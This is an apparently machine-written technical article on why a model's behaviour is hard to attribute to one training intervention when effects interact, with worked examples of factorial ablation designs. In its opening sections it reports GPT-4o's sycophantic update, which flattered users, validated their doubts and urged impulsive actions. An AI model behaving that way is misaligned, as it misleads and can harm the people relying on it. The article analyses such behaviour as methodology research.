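# Attributing Model Behavior to Training Interventions When Their Effects Do Not Add

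## What an attribution claim says

Attributing a language model's behavior means tracing it to something its developers did, usually a training intervention. A training intervention is a deliberate change to how developers train a model, such as filtering its data, adding a set of example answers, or adding a reward. People who make such attributions tend to name one intervention and assume that its effect is additive, meaning that it contributes a fixed amount whatever the other interventions are. Many effects are not additive, in which case a claim such as "human feedback made the chatbot flatter people" can be true on one reading and false on another.

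An episode at OpenAI shows the difficulty of attributing a model's behavior to individual training changes. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers test many minor training changes independently, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company's "early assessment" was that each may have helped tip the model into sycophancy when combined.

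One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal is a score for the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI wrote that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. It also believed that the changes "in aggregate" had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check." The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase.

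OpenAI published no ablation, in which the model is retrained without one or more of the changes and the results are compared, so outsiders cannot say how much of the sycophancy to attribute to the thumbs ratings. Several accounts named a single cause anyway. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported that OpenAI's teams had identified "the culprit" as training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic chatbots mislead novices, cites OpenAI's longer account as naming the thumbs signal as the cause, and says that "this change" weakened the primary reward, where OpenAI had written "these changes." OpenAI's teams may have had better evidence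 than the company published.

### The stages of training

Most language models go through a similar sequence of stages, and developers can intervene at any of them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a fully open family of models, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge and one to teach the model to handle long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took nine.

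Data filtering removes documents before the model sees them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that knew little about dual-use biology, which could help someone make a weapon. Their software searched each document for terms on a blocklist and removed every flagged document from the pretraining text, 8.42% of the total. In one version of the final training phase, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

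Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on SFT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the version that became standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Then they had people rank the model's outputs and trained a reward model to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

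*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The method, known as DPO, trains the model directly on pairs of responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

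Real pipelines vary a good deal. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight post-training stages, with SFT first and RLHF last. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. The process also repeats in production, where companies keep updating their preference data and reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

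What matters most for attribution is that later stages depend on earlier ones. The usual objective in RLHF is

expected reward − β × (divergence from the SFT model),

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the new model near the old one. So the SFT model is both the starting point and the anchor, and DPO has the same anchor. There is a more basic dependence too. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. *What Broke & Why* gives a case in which a short SFT pass over a few hundred examples brought a model to the point where some attempts passed and others failed, and only then did reinforcement learning have anything to work with. The same reinforcement learning stage would have had almost no effect without the SFT. Nor can anyone simply peel a stage off a finished model. As *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out, SFT and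 RLHF change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

### From a claim to a question

"X caused this behavior" is shorthand for a comparison between two models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a paper on tracing behavior to training examples, expresses this comparison as the behavior measured after an intervention minus the behavior of a base model. Calculating the difference requires specifying the outcome, the pipeline used for comparison, the settings of the other interventions, and what replaces anything removed.

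The outcome is the measured behavior, and small differences in its definition matter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the common belief that human preference data teaches models to flatter, counting agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction or resistance. In three datasets, the responses people preferred were more agreeable on balance, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of an open platform, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries. These figures describe the data, not models trained on it, but they suggest that "RLHF causes sycophancy" is underspecified,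 because the effect may depend on who gives the feedback and which kind of agreement is measured.

An attribution claim also depends on which training pipeline is used for comparison. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an automated judge whose grading instructions either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasizing these values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them, but this difference doesn't show how either version compares with no such training at all. The GPT-4o case has a similar limitation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI went back to, released in late March, was among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. A comparison with that version measures only what the April changes added.

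An attribution claim needs to state the settings of the other interventions because they can change the answer. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), which traces odd model behaviors to SFT data, limits its attribution to that stage. It gives preliminary evidence that later reinforcement learning can either weaken or strengthen the behaviors SFT introduced.

People most often forget to say what replaced the data or training stage they removed. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents, they repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same 550 billion tokens. In the final phase of the version with the classifier, they filled the gap with documents that the blocklist had caught and the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same. If they had used random web text instead, they would have tested the loss of dangerous biology and the loss of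 science together. Removing SFT from a DPO pipeline also requires a replacement, because DPO needs a reference model. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by training on the preferred responses, so a model trained "without SFT" this way has still had another kind of fine-tuning.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) give an example of a carefully specified claim in *Rewriting History*. They tested whether a model learns a fact, such as the capital of France, from documents that mention both "Paris" and "France." Starting from a checkpoint of a partly trained model, they replaced those documents in the next batch of data with unrelated ones and trained on the batch again. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, so the documents were one cause of the learning but not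 the only one. Replacing every document that mentioned either term eliminated the learning, but this changed 17.3% to 43.7% of the batch, and such large replacements also shift word frequencies and subject matter.

A complete attribution claim for GPT-4o might be that the rate of inappropriate agreement on a fixed test would fall by a specified number of points if we dropped the thumbs signal from the April recipe, gave its weight back to the primary reward, and kept the memory and data changes.

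### Two interventions, four models

Let S be a set of interventions, and let v(S) be the outcome when developers apply exactly those interventions and hold everything else fixed, including the order of the stages. Since Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even from exact repeats of a training run, v(S) is best understood as an average over repeated runs. With two interventions, A and B, the four values are v(none), v(A), v(B) and v(AB). The number of values doubles with each added intervention, so three interventions give eight, and designing ablations takes some thought.

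A simple effect is the change from one intervention while the others stay at stated settings. A has two of them:

- without B: v(A) − v(none)
- with B: v(AB) − v(B)

The main effect of A is the average of the two. The interaction is the difference between them, the second minus the first:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The last term is needed because v(A) and v(B) each include the starting level, so subtracting both removes it twice. The formula is symmetric in A and B, so adding A changes B's simple effect by the same amount as adding B changes A's. If the interaction is zero, the two interventions are additive, meaning their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

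The numbers below are invented. In the first case, the outcome is the rate of inappropriate agreement, A is a thumbs reward, and B is a memory change. In the second case, the outcome is the rate of toxic answers, A is a data filter, and B is safety fine-tuning.

| | Inappropriate agreement | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 10% | 40% |
| v(A) | 12% | 10% |
| v(B) | 13% | 10% |
| v(AB) | 30% | 8% |
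| Interaction | +15 points | +28 points |

The first case is a synergy because the interventions' combined effect is 20 points, more than the 5-point sum of their separate effects. The second is a redundancy because the combined effect is smaller than the sum. Each intervention alone cuts toxicity by 30 points, but both together cut it by only 32. The interaction is positive in both cases, so its sign means little unless the directions of the separate effects are known. When A and B push in opposite directions, neither term fits well, and it is better to report the four values.

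In the first case, the thumbs reward adds 2 points without the memory change and 17 with it. The main effect is the equally weighted average, 9.5, which is not the effect in either situation. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (Zhao and Ding, 2021) points out that equal weighting is only a convention. If a third of the models in use will have the memory change, weights of two thirds without it and one third with it are more relevant, and the main effect drops to 7. The paper also shows that changing the weights moves the main effect by the change in weight times the interaction, so the choice of weights matters unless the interaction is zero.

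OpenAI's account does not establish synergy, even though the changes looked fine separately and turned out badly together. The company had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so "beneficial" referred to other measures. Each change could have added a little unmeasured sycophancy, and the effects could have been additive, with a sum large enough for users to notice. The remark about the weakened primary reward does suggest an interaction, because a thumbs signal that makes little difference when the primary reward is strong could determine which answer wins when it is weak. But OpenAI offered this as a belief and published none of the four values for any pair of changes.

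### Three questions that sound alike

When effects are additive, the effect of X alone, the change from removing X now, and X's share of the result are all the same size. When X interacts with another intervention, they differ.

The effect of A alone is v(A) − v(none). In the toxicity example, the data filter alone cuts toxic answers by 30 points. The effect of removing A now depends on v(AB) − v(B). Removing the filter raises toxicity by just 2 points, because the fine-tuning prevents most of the same toxic answers. A developer who ran only the removal test might conclude that the filter was useless and drop it. If a colleague dropped the fine-tuning for the same reason, toxicity would return to 40%.

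Removing an intervention now can also leave some of its earlier effects in place. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The evidence is much better than for GPT-4o. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the reward tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Yet mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never launched with the personality, and OpenAI found many goblins in that model's SFT data. It attributes this to outputs from rewarded models having entered later training sets. If so, dropping the reward from a new model while keeping its SFT data would remove less than the reward had caused over several generations. OpenAI both dropped the reward and filtered the data, so it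 gives no separate figure for either change.

The question of shares differs from the others because measurement alone can't answer it. In the sycophancy example, the two changes together add 20 points. The thumbs reward alone adds 2 and the memory change alone adds 3, so the other 15 appear only when both are present. Dividing those 15 points requires a rule. One of several possible rules splits them evenly, which gives totals of 9.5 points for the thumbs reward and 10.5 for the memory change.

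A word like "culprit" doesn't distinguish between these questions. Removing the thumbs reward lowers inappropriate agreement from 30% to 13%, so someone who tries only that may reasonably think they have found the culprit. Someone who removes only the memory change sees a fall to 12% and may think the same. The two drops add up to 35 points, but the whole rise was 20 points, so they can't be separate shares of it.

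## Running ablations that can reveal an interaction

Measuring an interaction between two interventions requires four models, but published ablations often include only three, and adding the fourth can reverse the conclusion. The table lists five designs for a pipeline with k interventions, each of which developers can switch on or off.

| Design | Training runs | k = 3 | k = 8 | What it measures |
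|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | k + 1 | 4 | 9 | Each effect with all the others present |
| Add one in | k + 1 | 4 | 9 | Each effect with all the others absent |
| Cumulative ladder | k + 1 | 4 | 9 | Each effect with only the earlier ones present |
| Fractional factorial | 2^(k−p) | 4 | 16 | Main effects, mixed with some interactions |
| Full factorial | 2^k | 8 | 256 | Every simple effect and every interaction |

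A fractional factorial design uses a half, a quarter or a smaller fraction of the full set, and p is the number of times the set is halved. The table uses p = 1 for three interventions and p = 4 for eight.

### One change at a time

In a leave-one-out ablation, developers train the full pipeline, then retrain it once without each of its k interventions. Comparing each of these runs with the full one shows how much the omitted intervention adds to the current recipe, which is what developers need to know when deciding whether to drop it. The comparison doesn't show what the intervention would do in a different recipe. For example, *Everything in Moderation* (2026) tests mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, by omitting it and keeping the SFT and reinforcement learning that follow. Mid-training adds 4.36 percentage points here, but it might add more or less to a model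 that gets no post-training.

In an add-one-in ablation, developers start with a bare pipeline and add each intervention on its own. The design suits quick screening, but it misses anything that works only in combination. For example, *Fisher-R1* (2026) trains a 7B model to test statistical hypotheses. Under strict scoring, the base model scores 36.3% on the easier part of the benchmark. SFT alone gives 30.2%, reinforcement learning alone gives 44.4%, and the two together give 65.7%. A developer who tested each stage only on its own would have dropped SFT, although it adds 21.3 points when reinforcement learning follows. The apparent loss from SFT alone may be noise, since the base and SFT-only scores have margins of about 5 points, but even allowing for those margins, the SFT-only result does not suggest a 21-point gain.

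A cumulative ladder adds interventions one after another and reports the gain at each step. In a staged pipeline, it requires little more than a single training run, because each stage leaves a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that developers can test. *CALM Before the STORM* (2025) presents such a ladder as an ablation. Accuracy rises from 57.1% to 58.7% after SFT and to 68.9% after reinforcement learning, and the paper describes these steps as the stages' "distinct contributions." But the 10.2-point gain measures the effect of reinforcement learning on a model that already had SFT, and the ladder includes no model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

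The steps of a ladder always sum exactly to the total improvement, however strongly the interventions interact, so their effects can look additive when they are not. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) trained enough models to build the ladder in either order. The base model solved 9.1% of problems. SFT alone raised this to 34.1%, and GRPO alone, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, raised it to 23.5%. SFT followed by GRPO reached 58.3%. If SFT comes first in the ladder, the two stages seem to contribute about equally, with 25.0 points for SFT and 24.2 for GRPO. If GRPO comes first, its contribution is 14.4 points and that of SFT is 34.8.

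An add-one-in ablation has some power to detect interactions if the developer does one more run, training the full pipeline, and compares its score with the additive prediction, which is the bare score plus all the separate gains. Here the prediction is 48.5% and the result was 58.3%, a synergy of 9.8 points. The same check works for a leave-one-out ablation if the developer adds the bare model. In *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), where models learn to ask questions that expose hidden disagreement, the full recipe scores 51.8%. Removing reinforcement learning lowers the score by 13.7 points and removing SFT lowers it by nearly 24, which together exceed the 23.8 points that the full recipe gains over the baseline.

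With two interventions, this extra run completes the set of four models. With more than two, a mismatch shows that some of them interact but not which ones. A match doesn't prove additivity, since a synergy and a redundancy can cancel out.

### Factorial designs and aliasing

A full factorial design involves training a model with every combination of interventions. It is the only design here that measures every interaction, including those among three or more interventions. It also reuses every run. With three interventions, the same eight models are enough to estimate all three main effects, each by comparing the four models that have the intervention with the four that don't. Medical researchers like the design for this reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a depression trial that needed 632 participants to test its treatment components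 together, where the alternative was seven separate experiments.

Training every combination of interventions soon takes too many runs, so a fractional design trains only some of the combinations. This causes aliasing, where two different effects produce exactly the same pattern in the chosen runs, so the data can't separate them.

The earlier invented example of sycophancy, with the thumbs reward as A and the memory change as B, shows how this happens. Now add a third change, C, fresher training data, which in truth has no effect at all. A half fraction of the eight combinations might consist of these four runs:

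| Run | A | B | C | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | off | 12% |
| 2 | off | on | off | 13% |
| 3 | off | off | on | 10% |
| 4 | on | on | on | 30% |

The two runs with C average 20%, and the two without it average 12.5%, so the fresher data appears to add 7.5 points even though it had no effect. The 7.5 points are half of the 15-point interaction between A and B. C is on in exactly those runs where A and B are both on or both off, so the same sum estimates both C's effect and the interaction. Training the same four models again with new random seeds wouldn't separate the two. Training the other four combinations would, because C's estimated effect in those runs is −7.5 points, which makes its estimated effect across all eight runs zero.

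Researchers who test only some of the possible combinations can choose which effects they will be unable to tell apart. *Key nutritional factors and interactions during larval development of pikeperch (Sander lucioperca)* tested eight nutrients in 16 diets instead of 256, using a design that separated the main effects from each other and from every interaction between two nutrients. Sixteen runs allow 15 independent comparisons, and the main effects take eight of them, so the 28 possible pairs have to share the remaining seven, four to each. A developer using such a design could learn that some pair in a group of four interacts, and could then find which one with a few extra runs.

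*The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments*, a review for tissue engineers, recommends fractional designs only when interactions are negligible compared with the main effects. That advice is right for the four-run example but too strict for the pikeperch design, which can still estimate main effects when pairs of factors interact. If the question is about the interactions themselves, however, a small fractional design can suggest which ones might exist but can't confirm them.

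### Toxic pretraining data and DPO

Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data and training on human preferences are both common ways to make a model less toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a case in which filtering makes the later preference training much less effective.

They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4, a collection of cleaned web text, mixed with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models with different seeds for each share of 4chan. After applying various methods to reduce toxicity, they had the models continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, a dataset of harmless and toxic statements, many of them about minorities. Perspective API, an automated rating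 tool, scored the continuations from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic.

Treating the filter as the intervention, the results for 10% toxic data form a two-by-two table:

| Toxigen toxicity | No later training | With DPO | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% toxic data | 49.50 | 27.45 | −22.05 |
| Toxic data kept out | 41.40 | 38.86 | −2.54 |
| Effect of keeping it out | −8.10 | +11.41 | Interaction: +19.51 |

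Keeping the toxic data out lowers toxicity by 8.10 points in a model with no later training but raises it by 11.41 points in a model with DPO. If the effects of the two measures added, the model with both would score 49.50 − 8.10 − 22.05 = 19.35. It scored 38.86, about twice that. The least toxic of the four models was trained on 4chan data and then with DPO.

A developer who already uses both measures and runs a leave-one-out ablation finds that removing the filter cuts toxicity from 38.86 to 27.45, and concludes that the filter does harm. A developer who starts with neither and adds the filter sees toxicity fall from 49.50 to 41.40, and concludes that it helps. Each conclusion is correct for the comparison that developer made. Adding the measures one at a time in the order of training takes toxicity from 49.50 to 41.40 to 38.86. In that sequence the filter accounts for three quarters of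 the improvement, and the best model, which omits the filter, is never tested. Averaged over both settings, the filter raises toxicity by only 1.66 points, because its two opposite effects nearly cancel.

On a second test, Real Toxicity Prompts, the filter lowers toxicity by 14.93 points without DPO and raises it by 16.65 points with DPO. The additive prediction for the filter and DPO together is −1.91, which is an impossible score. This illustrates that the size of an interaction depends partly on the measurement scale.

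The pattern is weaker for SFT. Fine-tuned models score 37.62 with 10% toxic data and 39.27 without it, so filtering makes the score 1.65 points worse, a small difference given only two seeds per setting. The pattern is strongest for steering, which isn't a training intervention. Steering finds directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushes the activity away from them as the model writes. Weak steering lowers the score to 16.25 for the model with toxic data but only to 36.30 for the clean model, with almost no damage to either model's general ability to predict text. Strong steering lowers the scores to 2.63 and 19.82 but damages that ability considerably, especially in the model with toxic data.

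The DPO column in the table may show the combined effect of SFT and DPO, because Li and colleagues don't state whether DPO started from the pretrained models or the fine-tuned ones. They used general instruction data for SFT and a preference dataset called UltraFeedback for DPO, and they cite the recipe of another 1B model, AMD-OLMo. If DPO came after SFT, then SFT would account for 11.88 of the 22.05-point drop in the model with toxic data, and DPO for the other 10.17. There would still be an interaction, since the disadvantage from filtering would grow from 1.65 points after SFT to 11.41 after DPO, but it would be wrong to attribute all of the interaction to DPO.

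Li and colleagues explain the result by how models represent concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions it uses for them overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement by how much its direction overlaps with the nearest other one. In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 features, a rare feature became less entangled as they added data about it. Simple classifiers using Olmo-1B's internal activity recognized toxic text slightly better when the model had trained on 25% toxic data than on none. If toxicity has a more distinct representation, later methods can suppress it without disturbing much else.

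This account fits steering well because steering acts on those directions. It is a reasonable guess for DPO, but Li and colleagues didn't measure whether less entangled models respond better to DPO. A better representation also can't fully explain the results, because the classifiers improved with 25% toxic data, while steered toxicity was lowest at 10% and rose beyond that.

The experiment has other limits, since the models are small and trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, 4chan is an extreme source, and toxicity is a single trait. Because the amount of clean text was constant, models with toxic data also trained on more text overall. Li and colleagues report an equal-token comparison for general knowledge but not for toxicity. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a large developer should filter, but much better evidence that testing a filter on the pretrained model alone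 can give the wrong sign for the filter's effect.

No direct replication attempt seems to have been published by December 2026. The closest later work is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic documents about aligned or misaligned AI at different points in training. Without post-training, adding the documents late had the largest effect on misalignment. After post-training, the trend was less clear, and models that saw the documents about aligned AI throughout training gave the fewest misaligned answers, 13.2% compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in the last 1% of training. Post-training therefore changed which timing looked best, but the study covers a different trait and doesn't test whether bad data can help.

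### How developers ablate their own pipelines

Reports on open models mostly combine add-one-in tests with occasional tests of everything together. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used short training runs called microanneals to screen candidate datasets for the second stage of training. In the standard version, they trained a model on 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion of web text, then compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. In the math tests, the baseline was the model before any of this extra training, so the measured gains include whatever the web text contributed.

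Tested separately, five of the math sources in the final mix raised scores on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, by 38.2, 27.4, 13.9, 13.0 and 8.4 points. These gains can't add, because they sum to 100.9 points and the maximum score is 100. The sources must be partly redundant, but the separate tests can't show which ones the mix could do without.

Ettinger and colleagues detected the joint effects with five rounds of integration tests. In these tests, they trained on a full candidate mix of 100 billion tokens, then applied SFT to check that the gains lasted. They also left out all the instruction data and worked reasoning together, keeping the number of tokens the same, and the average score fell from 50.7 to 48.8. Leaving out a whole group saves runs and makes sense when its members are likely to be redundant, because removing them one at a time could make each look useless.

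Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a different baseline for the same kind of test. Half the data in each trial run comes from the mix used in the previous large run, and half from the new source. Each trial still tests one new source, but it measures that source's effect alongside data similar to what the real model will train on.

Outsiders usually have only the checkpoints that developers release. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies 13 of them from Olmo 3, including the models after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, which form a ladder of successive stages. Six more had reinforcement learning straight from the base model. These six are an imperfect substitute for the missing part of a factorial design, because most were trained on rewards for a single area such as math or code and so differ from the main models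 in more than the absence of SFT and DPO.

Some researchers do vary training stages in combination. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) pretrained four models with different reasoning data, or none, then fine-tuned them on reasoning data of varying quality and applied reinforcement learning. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a single training sequence can't separate a stage's effect from what the model inherited. They compared five sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. The training data favored one social group's opinions over another's, and they measured how far the models exaggerated this imbalance. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO followed DPO and remained strong when the order was reversed.

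An ordinary factorial design would have missed this, because it varies which stages a model gets but not their order. With three stages, allowing every order raises the number of models from eight to 16. Some combinations in a design don't produce a model worth testing, however. Liu and colleagues avoided most of the 16 by always putting SFT first, because without it the models couldn't reliably answer in the required format.

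Alyakin, Stryker and colleagues (2025) ran a full factorial over training stages in *Repurposing the scientific literature with vision-language models*. They trained a 34B model in three stages to answer questions about neurosurgical images. The first stage adjusts only the layers that translate image features for the language model, the second teaches general medicine, and the third teaches neurosurgery. They trained all eight combinations of these stages and tested them on 1,282 multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4o. The starting model answered 68.73% correctly, and the model trained with all three stages answered 76.41% correctly.

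The first stage alone cut accuracy to 53.37%, a loss of 15.36 points, apparently because the model became worse at following instructions. Including it in the full pipeline made no difference. The stage would therefore have looked very harmful in an add-one-in ablation but useless in a leave-one-out ablation. Alyakin and colleagues conclude that all the stages are complementary, but their figures support this only for the later ones. On a second set of questions, including the first stage added 1.54 points, well within chance. The factorial does show that the later stages repair the damage from the first.

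### When each run is expensive

When the interventions are whole training stages, a factorial design takes less training time than the number of runs suggests, because models can share their early training. At the speeds Alyakin and colleagues report, the three stages of their base recipe take 3.5, 1.5 and 3 hours. Leave-one-out with saved checkpoints would take 15.5 hours. All eight combinations would take 18.5, since the only additional model to train is the one with the third stage alone.

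The saving is even greater for a pretraining filter and a later stage. A leave-one-out ablation of the filter already involves training two models through every stage, one with the filter and one without. Testing both models before and after the later stage fills in the two-by-two table with no further training. When pretraining takes much longer than post-training, as it did for Olmo 3, the second pretraining run accounts for most of the added training time, so a developer who has completed it has no good reason to stop at three of the four models.

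Developers can't make this saving when the interventions fall within one stage, such as several reward signals or dozens of data sources. They turn instead to proxy models, small models they train to predict an intervention's effect on a large one. Ettinger and colleagues chose their pretraining mix by training many models of only 30 million parameters, each on a different random mix, and fitting a regression that predicts performance from the proportions. When new data arrived, they froze the existing mix and treated it as a single source. This avoided many runs, but it assumes the new data doesn't change the best proportions among the old.

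Small proxy models can rank datasets differently when a training setting changes. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125M model on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, reversed which version was better, so the data and the learning rate interact. They recommend training proxies with a tiny learning rate. Across 23 data recipes, this raised the rank correlation between the small model's results and those of carefully tuned 1B models above 0.95.

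Someone looking for interactions should be wary of this remedy. Wang and colleagues explain it with an approximation for the change in test loss after one training step:

change in loss ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient from the training data (the direction in which the data pushes the model), g_val is the gradient of the test loss, and H describes how the test loss curves. Suppose two data sources contribute gradients g_A and g_B, so that g = g_A + g_B. The first term then splits into a separate part for each source. The second also contains an interaction, η² g_AᵀHg_B, which exists only when both sources are present and becomes negligible when the learning rate is tiny. Wang and colleagues were ranking whole recipes and didn't study interactions, but their argument implies that such proxies will tend to make data sources look additive whether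 or not they are.

Interactions can also change with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each post-training stage of OLMo 2 narrowed the range of text a model might write in a storytelling task. In the 7B model, SFT narrowed it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, SFT narrowed it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. These are ladder steps, and the training recipes may differ between the sizes, so the results don't isolate an interaction with scale. They do show that the stage with the larger effect in a small model can have the smaller effect in a larger one.

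Reflection AI handles the risk by testing each pretraining change at several sizes, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, before training the final model, which has 23 billion. It found little signal below half a billion active parameters, and it treats any change in compute efficiency under 5% as noise. Compute efficiency is the computation the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, divided by what the new one used. Periodically, the team bundles many proposals and trains a model at the next size up, partly to discover interactions early. If a bundle falls short of its predicted gain, there is a problem, but someone then has to split the bundle to find the pair responsible.

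Most teams can first screen many interventions with a fractional design on proxies of two or more sizes, then train all four models for the few pairs that the screen suggests may interact. It also makes sense to train all four for pairs with a plausible reason to interact, even if the screen shows nothing. For example, a filter may remove the material a later stage would have worked on, or an SFT stage may produce the first successful attempts for reinforcement learning to reward. A team that can afford only one more full-size run should use it on the combination where the additive prediction and the proxies disagree most. In the toxic-data experiment, that would have been the model with both the filter and DPO, which most developers would have shipped without checking.

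## Telling a real interaction from an artifact

When the scores of four models don't add up, the cause may be an interaction, but it may also be the scale used to measure the outcome, chance differences between training runs, or something that changed along with the interventions, such as the number of training steps. Developers can check for each of these.

### The scale of measurement

In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B vision-language model to draft an answer, check it against a safety policy and then revise it. They first used SFT on 5,000 worked examples of this routine, then reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers. In the ablation, they tested the models on three kinds of jailbreak (attacks that try to get a model to comply with harmful requests). On average, the base model responded safely 43.9% of the time, the model with SFT alone 90.2%,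 the model with reinforcement learning alone 81.6%, and the model with both 98.9%. The model with both scored 99.9%, 97.0% and 99.8% on the three attacks.

If the gains added in percentage points, the model with both stages would be safe 127.9% of the time. Gains this large must look redundant in percentage points because the rate can't exceed 100%, so the 29-point shortfall is poor evidence about how the two stages work together.

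Odds have no such ceiling. The base model gave 0.78 safe responses for each unsafe one. SFT alone multiplied those odds by 11.8, and reinforcement learning alone multiplied them by 5.7. Applying both multipliers gives odds of about 52 to 1, or 98.1% safe. Multiplying the odds is the same as adding the effects in log-odds. A third option is to assume that each stage removes a fixed fraction of the remaining unsafe responses.

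| Scale | Predicted safe rate with both | Measured | Apparent interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 127.9% | 98.9% | Large redundancy |
| Log-odds | 98.1% | 98.9% | Slight synergy |
| Fraction of unsafe responses removed | 96.8% | 98.9% | Synergy |

Log-odds come closest, but they don't work for every attack. One of the three attacks hides a harmful request in a mirrored image. The base model responded safely to it 6.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% after SFT alone and 59.5% after reinforcement learning alone. Log-odds predict 99.5% for both stages together, but the measured rate was 97.0%, so the model gave about six times as many unsafe responses as predicted. The two stages are partly redundant against this attack, which the average across attacks doesn't show.

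Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions*, a 2024 textbook, gives a simulated example in which taking the logarithm of the outcome removes a clear interaction. A monotone transformation, which preserves the order of the scores, cannot remove an interaction in which an effect changes sign. If A raises the outcome without B and lowers it with B, it will still do so on the new scale, whereas additivity would require A to have the same effect in both settings. In the toxic-data experiment, filtering lowered toxicity without DPO and raised it with DPO, so no monotone transformation can remove that interaction.

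Suppose there are only two interventions and four scores, and each intervention moves the score in the same direction whether or not the other is applied. There is then always a monotone scale on which the interaction is exactly zero, so someone who chooses the scale after seeing the results can make the interaction disappear. Developers should choose the scale in advance and report all four raw scores.

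The right scale depends on the decision. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, heavy asbestos exposure by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. The combined figure is far below the 221.3 expected if the risks multiplied. It is somewhat above the 30.9 expected if they added, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. That depends on the number of extra cancers, so they needed the additive scale. On that scale, smoking added about as much risk for people exposed to asbestos as for others. A developer who wants to know how many harmful responses users will see should likewise use percentage points, even if a ceiling effect produces the interaction. Log-odds are more useful for judging whether two stages work independently.

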